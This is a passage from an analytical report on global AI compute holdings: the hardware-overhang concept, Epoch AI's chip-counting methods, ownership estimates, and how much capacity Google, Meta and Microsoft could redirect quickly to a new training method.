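# Who holds AI computing capacity, and who could redirect it quickly after a research breakthrough

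## What surplus compute is and what a sprint would require

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies and governments had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Most of that hardware is busy, but research sometimes changes what hardware is worth. If somebody found a training method that got far more out of the same chips, a firm or state that could move a large share of its compute to the method within weeks or a few months might pull well ahead before rivals or regulators reacted. In this report, a sprint is a move of this kind, and a holder is any firm or state that owns, rents or can command AI compute.

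Listing the holders who could sprint is harder than counting chips, because the company that owns the hardware may not control its use. A customer may have the right to use it for years, so a company that owns almost no chips can decide every day what a million of them will do.

### Training runs and the units of compute

A model such as those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using huge amounts of data to improve the model's outputs, and a training run is one such job from start to finish. Developers normally begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data gathered in bulk, and then train it further for particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Research also uses some of the chips, because teams run many small experiments to find out which ideas work.

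The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do each second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. No run reaches the rated speed, because data takes time to arrive from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves, so at 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips do the work of 400 running at full rated speed.

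To add up different makes of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, or uses 16-bit operations if the chip doesn't support 8-bit. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Because the conversion leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, two fleets with the same H100e could take quite different times to finish the same run.

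### The hardware overhang

The idea that a stock of chips could suddenly become much more powerful dates back to at least 2010. That October, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, and Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, gave a talk about whether hardware or software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises it. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, with little computing power left for extra copies, and further progress can go only as fast as people build more machines. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving during the long search for the missing idea. Once someone finds it, there is far more computing power than one system needs, and the system's makers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg called this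 surplus a "hardware overhang". He and Shulman concluded that the transition would be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public. Bostrom wrote that when human-level software arrives, "enough computing power may already be available to run vast numbers of copies". According to Bostrom, a project's computing power rises roughly in line with its spending in the short term. Cloud services let it expand without waiting for deliveries, though it might prefer its own machines for secrecy. A little later, the price rises as buyers compete for existing capacity, but if only one project has mastered the technique, it has bargaining power and may pay less. New factories come last and take years. His qualification about the cost of expansion still applies, since a thousandfold increase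 is cheap for a program that starts on a personal computer but not for one that starts on a supercomputer.

Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls the same thing "computing overhang" and describes AIs being copied across the world's hardware until they outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference entry from a forecasting project, bases its definition on hardware that people can *divert* to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. The word "divert" is useful here because this report is about who could redirect computing capacity quickly.

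A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers should already be using lots of it. By the time an AI reaches human level, its makers will probably have exploited every easy source of improvement, including hardware. This is a good reason to doubt that chips will be lying unused, but a much weaker reason to doubt that chips fully occupied with other work could be redirected.

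The overhang was a theoretical idea until 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) warned that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms within months. No such jump came that fast. The overhang Jones described was largely unspent money, which takes time to turn into working data centres.

By late 2024, much of the money had been spent on chips. News organisations then reported that leading developers were getting smaller gains than they had expected from larger pretraining runs. If the reports were right, the industry was making its largest ever hardware purchase just as the main known way of using that hardware was becoming less effective. To people who knew the older argument, this looked like Sandberg and Shulman's software-limited case, in which the hardware is in place but the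 necessary software advance has not yet been made.

Instead, developers found further gains in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in letting models work for longer on each problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the growth of training compute with the growth of the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The two trend lines have nearly the same slope. Demand was also high enough to use the available chips. Epoch AI reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent during the year to May. The price would not have risen like that if there had been a glut of chips.

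People have also cited the overhang in policy arguments for and against advancing AI quickly. Some held that moving quickly was safer because the best models would then always need most of the world's hardware, so no single discovery could put a backlog of spare hardware to use. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this reasoning in 2023 and then set about building far more hardware. The site's better objection is that when a training run ends, its chips are free to run large numbers of copies of the new model, so even a developer with no spare chips creates a small overhang each time it finishes a model.

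Deliberate restraint could create a larger surplus. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its compute keeps growing, so it can catch up afterwards. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to accumulated risk exposure during the wait but reduces later exposure by 0.201, so total exposure falls. This result depends on the assumption that the danger of each step forward rises in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than speed, the rapid catch-up could add risk.

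### Idle and redirectable capacity

Idle capacity means installed chips doing no paid or useful work. Redirectable capacity means chips now in use that a holder has the legal, technical and commercial power to move to a new task within a stated time. A holder can have a lot of redirectable capacity even when almost none of its chips are idle.

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100e. Customers have 57,000 on long contracts, the company's own products, such as a chatbot and the system that picks advertisements, use 25,000, and its researchers use 15,000. The remaining 3,000 are idle between jobs. The company can free another 15,000 within a week by telling its researchers to stop their current work. Over three months, it might also free 12,500 by running its products on half the hardware, with slower answers and worse advertisements. That makes 30,500 H100e available for a sprint, about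 ten times the idle capacity, but the company would lose revenue and abandon research. It can't use the 57,000 under contract without breaking those contracts, though the customers renting them may be able to start a new job on them the same afternoon.

An estimate of redirectable capacity means little without a time limit and some idea of what the holder would give up. A sprint may be possible even when data centres are full. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Holders were using the rest for other work, some of which they could stop.

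### Owner, operator and tenant

The contract customers in the example matter because three parties can have some control over the same chip. The owner has legal title to it. The operator runs the building, keeps the power and cooling on, and can physically disconnect the machine. The tenant pays to use the chip and chooses what it computes.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own models, and at first owned, operated and used it. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100e by Epoch AI's figures. The owner did not change, so a list of data centre owners would now be a poor guide to who could start a training run there.

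Compute can be rented through several layers of companies. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds, the newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models from machines that Microsoft controls; OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no say in how those machines are operated. Ownership can also be unclear, since outside investors sometimes own a share of a data centre and lenders sometimes hold one as security. Epoch AI's database assigns rented compute to the cloud company rather than the lab that uses it. This is a sensible rule for counting, but it credits almost no compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs most likely to sprint.

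### Three kinds of breakthrough

Who belongs on the list also depends on what somebody discovers.

The first possibility is that the new method takes little compute to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms already become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. A breakthrough of this kind would deliver several years of such gains at once. Training would then need thousands of chips or fewer, which a great many holders have, so the scarce resource would be knowledge of the method. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists this among the main drawbacks of an overhang, because it increases the number of organisations that can afford to build a very advanced system and might put one within reach of small teams.

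Far fewer holders could sprint on a method that proves useful only in a frontier-scale run, one as large as the biggest that leading developers attempt. The holder would have to clear a very large block of well-connected chips and keep it clear for weeks or months. Ten thousand chips in each of thirty countries are a poor substitute for 300,000 in one place, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

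The third possibility is a discovery that pays off mainly through experiments or mass inference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiments as the limit on algorithmic progress. In its model, the rate of improvement depends on experiment compute and on a term that allows for ideas getting harder to find. The model leaves out labour, which the paper defends as plausible and convenient. If that is roughly right, a holder with many chips for trials improves its methods faster than one with few, whatever the size of its largest single run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that an experiment can need a lot of hardware even if it uses few total operations. Testing a better way to split work between chips, for example, may require a great many chips at once.

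Mass inference means running many copies of a model, for instance as automated researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute to get total AI research effort, so a tenfold difference in inference compute matters as much as a tenfold difference in either of the other two. The copies need not exchange results at every step, so they can run on scattered chips, which favours holders of large fleets even if those fleets are poorly connected.

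A single discovery can require one kind of sprint and then another. A small lab might train a remarkable model on a few thousand chips and then find that the advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies of it.

### Four tests for a holder

A holder could sprint with a given block of chips only if it passes four tests.

1. The chips are installed and have power. Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be before the server is assembled, and installation then takes weeks or months. Electricity is a limit of its own, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition as C_req ≤ C_phys: the compute that a capability requires must not exceed what the available power, cooling, networking and buildings can support.

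2. The holder has the right to redirect them. For a tenant this is a matter of what the rental contract allows and how long it has to run. For an owner it depends on how much of the fleet it has promised to others, and on whether it can bear the loss of whatever its own chips were earning.

3. The holder has staff and software that can use the method. Code written for Nvidia's chips does not simply run on Google's or Amazon's, and a published idea still leaves a lot of engineering to do. Bostrom thought that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. A state with a hall full of chips and no team that has ever trained a large model fails here.

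4. No outsider can veto the move. The outsider may be a government that controls export licences, a lender with a claim on the hardware, or an operator that can cut off its tenant. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a decisive advance, in which case the holder's chips would still be part of a sprint, under somebody else's orders.

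Which tests matter most depends on the discovery. If a new method takes little compute to train, thousands of organisations could pass the first two tests, so who qualifies depends almost entirely on the third. Power, contracts and vetoes exclude the most organisations when the discovery requires a frontier-scale run.

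## Counting the chips and assigning them to owners

Applying those tests requires knowing roughly how many chips each holder has, and hardly any holder publishes the number. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which divides chip makers' revenue by the price of a chip, then splits the resulting total among the buyers. Each step involves enough guesswork to change a company's ranking.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

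Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, and its chips are the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales begins with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI compute, which excludes networking equipment. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, then divides by price to estimate how many of each were sold. Nvidia doesn't seem to publish list prices any more, so Epoch collects prices from the press and analysts. For 2025, it uses $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, a newer Blackwell-generation chip that Nvidia sells together with one of its own general-purpose processors. A billion dollars of GB200 revenue could therefore represent about 24,000 to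 30,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so if Huang was right, the model is short by about 850,000 H100e overall, which is more than xAI owned at the end of 2025. Epoch suggests that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell models than Epoch assumed, in which case the shortfall in computing power is smaller.

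Other chip makers disclose less. For Google's TPUs, Epoch estimates what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, and divides by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Amazon's Trainium chips have been the hardest to count. Until March 2026, Epoch inferred from the size of one Amazon project, Rainier, that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It then switched to figures Amazon had disclosed and cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data.

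The next step is to convert chips into H100e by their rated speed. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPUv7s during 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including the rest of the server, that is roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they count as nearly 1.4 million H100e. An older chip can count as less than one H100e. Nvidia sold an estimated 215,200 A100s, the model before the H100, in the third quarter of 2022, and they count as 67,855 H100e.

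Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, with combined computing power of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The two measures are easy to confuse because the totals happen to match, but Nvidia's share differs between them. It made about half of the chips and supplied over 66 per cent of the computing power.

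Since nearly every input is a range, Epoch uses a Monte Carlo method, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with a price, a product mix and a buyer's share drawn at random from their ranges. The published figure is the median result, and the 90 per cent interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For those A100s, the interval is 165,507 to 279,450 chips. Most intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

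These intervals cover only the sources of error that the modellers included. An interval of the usual width around the old estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would have had a lower end near 1.7 million, and the corrected figure is below that. The errors for different companies are also correlated. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch estimates, the estimate for every buyer should be lower, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more chips.

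### From chips to owners

Dividing Nvidia's chips among buyers is harder than counting them. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't disclose each customer's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures therefore uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3, Amazon for 7.5 and Google's parent company for 5.6. Total revenue includes products such as gaming chips, which these companies presumably don't buy, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is higher, at about 21 per cent.

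For 2025, Epoch had no new estimates of this kind, so it checked the old ones against each company's capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11 per cent of Nvidia's sales, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during 2025. That is hard to believe of a company building AI data centres so quickly, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. Oracle's share is less certain because the only outside estimate covers 2024. Epoch puts it at 7 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 sales, based mainly on Oracle's capital spending.

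Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10 per cent discount, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so Epoch adds up to 6 per cent to their chip counts.

For some owners, Epoch uses evidence other than revenue shares. It estimates xAI's chip count from the capacity of the company's two large data centres in Memphis. For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, it takes the electric power the company reports, 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, and works out how many chips of each generation that power could run. At plausible rental prices, those chips would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. None of the hyperscalers' figures can be checked as well. Epoch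 assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because neither company had completed significant sales to outsiders.

The table shows the result for the end of 2025. The figures for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported on the same data. "Other" is the total of about 20 million H100e minus the amounts held by the named owners.

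| Owner | H100e | Share of total | Range, or main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 3.1–4.5 million for TPUs alone |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Relies on analysts' estimates from 2024 and early 2025 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | Trainium is Epoch's least certain chip count |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 12% | Its share of AMD's AI chips could be 30–60% |
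| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | One outside estimate, for 2024 only |
| CoreWeave | about 852,000 | 4% | 811,000–866,000 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% | Mostly counts running sites, so probably low |
| China (all companies) | just over 1 million | 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips, perhaps 290,000–1.6 million |
| Other | about 3.2 million | 16% | Absorbs the errors in every other row |

Amazon and Meta are so close that another correction like the Trainium one could swap their ranks. Google's lead looks safe, since even the low estimate for its TPUs plus its Nvidia chips would leave it ahead of Microsoft's median. The "other" row is the least reliable. If Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is right, about 660,000 H100e in that row are actually in China, because the smugglers seem to have bought mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

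### Is ownership spreading out?

Write-ups of Epoch AI's data give different figures for the five hyperscalers' combined share. Network World wrote "more than 60%". Epoch's Substack put the share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2024. A later Epoch chart shows it rising from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Most of the difference comes from a bookkeeping error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that until 15 April the database counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it didn't subtract them from "other". This added about a million H100e to the world total. The five companies' own holdings, a little over 14 million H100e, didn't change. They are 71 per cent of the correct total of 20 million, rather than about two-thirds of 21 million. Another figure in circulation, about 60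 per cent, is lower because it is the five companies' share of Nvidia chips alone and leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums.

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned nearly four-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Owners outside the five hyperscalers lost share to Google and Microsoft, so ownership is not becoming more dispersed by share, but the amount of compute they own grew very quickly. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the start of the year. By the end of the year, everyone outside the five hyperscalers together owned about 5.8 million, nearly as much as the whole world had owned a year earlier. If a new method needs a fixed number of chips, this growth matters more than the fall in share.

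The number of separate owners in "other" is much less clear. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips, research bodies such as the US national laboratories, and the government-backed "sovereign AI" projects that made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. These categories overlap, since companies own most of the sovereign projects and some of those companies are neoclouds. Tesla provided one of the few exact figures, reporting 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025.

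CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for chips as well as revenue, those 15 companies average fewer than 60,000 H100e each. Dozens of owners could easily have tens of thousands of H100e, but hardly any of them would have several hundred thousand.

The trend towards concentration may already have turned. Nvidia said that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch lowered its estimates of the hyperscalers' shares for that quarter to match. Frontier labs have also begun to buy chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expects it to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs produced in 2026, so it is no longer accurate to count all TPUs as Google's, as it was through 2025. Broadcom's chief executive has since said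 that shipments to Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its concentration chart because the data were not final, but its figures for total sales are more recent. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. According to its *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power of the quarter before. Total sales in the last quarter of 2025 were roughly 4 million H100e. If sales then followed the trend, buyers added about 19 million more by the end of September 2026, and the table above describes only half of the chips that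 now exist.

### Public and private machines

An earlier dataset suggests a larger role for governments. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted individual machines instead of adding up sales. They searched company announcements, public rankings and the web, and found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each machine, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's fastest AI supercomputer at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

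The public share of capacity is almost certainly much lower than the dataset's figure of just under 20 per cent, which would make governments major holders. The dataset captures only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity, and public machines are easier to find than private ones. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a tally of AI clusters from public sources, notes that national systems often publish exact chip counts, whereas outsiders have to estimate private fleets. If Pilz and colleagues found nearly every public machine, those machines made up only 2 to 4 per cent of world capacity. They consider their overall distribution broadly representative, but say their coverage of TPUs is limited because Google hardly publicises them. Epoch's sales data also support a lower share. Even if governments and universities owned every chip in the "other" row, the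 public share outside China would be only 16 per cent, and neoclouds probably own much of that row.

Unlike counting sales, counting machines shows who has the large single blocks of computing capacity that a frontier-scale run needs. Site-by-site coverage has improved a great deal since 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, at only 86 sites.

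### Where the count goes wrong

Most of the table's figures count chips sold, not chips installed, so some of the chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, and about 12 million if they take two. The estimates differ this much because sales were growing fast, and a fifth of the chips counted were sold in the last three months of the year. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was deploying chips within weeks of getting access to a building. A delay of one quarter is therefore more likely, at least for experienced operators.

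The delay also distorts comparisons between owners. Most of xAI's 550,000 H100e were already in service, so they should be compared with the roughly 4 million that Google probably had running, not the 5 million it had bought. The totals also undercount slightly because they omit the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at the end of 2025.

Announcements are much less reliable than sales. Air Street Press tracks projects that use Grace-Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. In July 2026 it counted 100,128 chips in operation, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million that had only been announced, so just under 5 per cent of the total was running. The largest unfinished projects included up to 600,000 chips for the Saudi company Humain and 260,000 for a South Korean national programme. Counting announced chips as holdings would greatly overstate what those owners have.

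The 5 per cent figure, though, depends on what companies make public. Epoch estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is around 200,000 Blackwells at one site, twice what Air Street Press counted as running worldwide four months later. The index is useful for judging how far a particular project has got, but not for estimating what fraction of the Blackwells already sold are in use, so it doesn't justify discounting Epoch's sales figures by 95 per cent.

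Abilene also shows how hard it can be to name an owner. Oracle is reportedly buying all of the computing equipment, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or share in the site, and OpenAI is the tenant. Someone compiling a list from news reports could easily count the same chips three times under different names. Anthropic's first large purchase may be just as hard to assign to an owner. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help pay for computing capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI, and it closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June 2026 for Anthropic's one gigawatt, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch informally attributes chips in such cases to the company that seems to control them. This works better than strict legal title for listing who could redirect capacity quickly, but two careful researchers could reach different answers.

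Finally, rated speed is only a rough guide to useful speed. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet Epoch AI counts each as one H100e. Epoch says its conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and less accurate for work that depends on moving data in and out of memory. Running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, depends on memory in this way. In November 2026 Epoch published an index of inference capacity that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips are better at running agents than their H100e figures suggest. If the benefits of a breakthrough came from running large numbers of agents, the table would overstate the position of owners with older chips and understate that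 of owners who bought mostly in 2026.

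## What the five largest data-centre companies could redirect

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned a little over 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 10 million of them were probably running. Without taking chips away from outside customers, the five could have moved between 1 million and 3.2 million H100e to a new training method within three months. Most of that capacity was at Google and Meta, which used much of their fleets themselves. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about as many chips as Google and Meta, but had rented most of them out.

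The low estimate for each company counts only the chips its AI researchers use, with a cautious figure for the size of the lab. The high estimate uses a middling or generous figure for lab size and adds half of the chips used for the company's own products. The evidence on who uses the chips is fairly good for Google, rough for Meta, and mostly guesswork for the other three.

### Google

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its Cloud division that year, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Cloud rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini, Google's own family of models, for business customers. The share of Google's compute that goes to its AI lab, Google DeepMind,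 and to running the lab's models is therefore

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

where *c* is Cloud's share of the total, *a* is the part of Cloud's compute that runs DeepMind's models, and *b* is DeepMind's part of everything else. Epoch's central values are 50, 35 and 57 per cent, which give 46 per cent, or 1.58 million H100e. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

Google has published only *c*. Epoch infers *a* from the market for business AI, where it ranks Anthropic ahead of Google. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than that. The main evidence for *b* is an item in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, almost as much as OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google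 pays less for each unit of compute because it designs its own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40 per cent of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Cloud's half, because adding Gemini's consumer services would leave very little for advertising, search ranking, maps and translation.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025. If DeepMind did the same, its researchers had about 800,000 H100e. Applying the same share to the bottom of Epoch's range gives a low estimate of 500,000. Outside Cloud, Google had about 900,000 more running consumer products, and redirecting half of those as well would bring the high estimate to about 1.25 million. This excludes the 600,000 that run Gemini for businesses, which Google could redirect only by giving paying customers a worse service.

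Google does well on the other tests. It builds most of its own data centres, so few landlords could interfere, and its researchers already train large models on its own chips. It also has a routine for reallocating resources. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said the company weighs requests from internal teams and outside customers together, and adjusts as conditions change during the year. A sprint would be an extreme use of that process, and every division would be competing for the same chips. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the call that he expected supply to fall short throughout 2026. Google has even agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, a competitor, starting in October.

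### Meta

Meta has had almost no outside customers for its compute, so it could legally redirect nearly all the chips it owns. Epoch estimates that 1.72 million of Meta's own H100e were running at the end of 2025, and that slightly more than half went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. Including a little rented capacity, the lab had about 1 million H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. The remaining 830,000 or so of Meta's own H100e ran recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

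Meta doesn't publish how it splits its chips between recommenders and its AI lab. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 thought recommenders had 50 to 60 per cent of its GPUs, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the chips Meta added that year to the lab. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its "core business", but that includes spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of the total went to AI, recommenders might have received only 30 per cent of the AI spending.

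Meta has redirected chips before, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that, while trying to catch up with TikTok, Meta had too few GPUs to train the recommendation models for Reels, its short-video service, as fast as it wanted. Meta's feeds had mostly ranked a few thousand posts from accounts a person followed, but Reels had to choose from hundreds of millions of videos by strangers. To avoid another shortage, Zuckerberg ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order. He didn't know what the extra GPUs would be for, but guessed it would be something to do with recommendations. When ChatGPT appeared, Meta had GPUs available for language models.

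The Reels story is good evidence that hardware bought for one kind of AI can serve another, but weaker evidence that a company would take chips away from a working product, because Meta had deliberately bought more than Reels needed. In 2025 Meta also built up its lab mostly with new chips. Epoch estimates that the lab's compute roughly quadrupled that year, from 248,000 H100e to about 1 million, while the compute left for recommenders rose from around 310,000 to 830,000.

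If half of the lab's chips were for research, the low estimate for Meta is 300,000 H100e, using the bottom of Epoch's range. The high estimate is about 1.15 million, which adds half of the remaining 1.3 million to 500,000 from research. AMD chips supplied about a fifth of Meta's computing power, and adapting a method written for Nvidia chips to run on them might take weeks. Meta has never disclosed a training run close to this scale. The largest it reported in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, although it had built a cluster of 100,000.

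Meta is renting more computing capacity. In 2025 it signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and the neocloud Nebius that may be worth $7–8 billion a year in total, but few of the chips they cover were available to Meta by December. At the $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour that Epoch assumes Meta pays, the contracts would eventually provide about 530,000 to 760,000 H100e. Meta would then decide how to use some of Google's and Oracle's chips.

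### Microsoft

Around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company was no longer short of chips, but had some in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings close to a power supply. He didn't say how many. These chips are the nearest thing to an idle stockpile that any of the five companies has admitted to, but they fail the first test because they can't be used until they have power. Microsoft could in principle make room for them by removing older machines. By Epoch's figures, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts with its share of the server and other equipment, while a GB200 takes about 830 watts per H100e, so the same electricity would support about 75 per cent more computing. But GB200 racks need liquid cooling, which many older halls don't have, and refitting a hall would take up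 much of the three months.

Microsoft then began to bring buildings into service quickly, and in January 2026 it reported adding nearly a gigawatt of capacity in the last three months of 2025. Even during a shortage, it was keeping new chips that it could have rented out. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure, its cloud service, would have grown by more than 40 per cent, instead of 39, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. She explained that Microsoft first meets the needs of its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, then those of research, and gives Azure what remains.

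It is unclear how many chips Microsoft keeps for itself. If it was running the same share of its purchased chips as Google, it had about 2.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was renting a large part of them. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models itself, for its own products and for developers. Epoch AI thinks the machines used for this could have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. OpenAI has not received a share of the revenue from those machines since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

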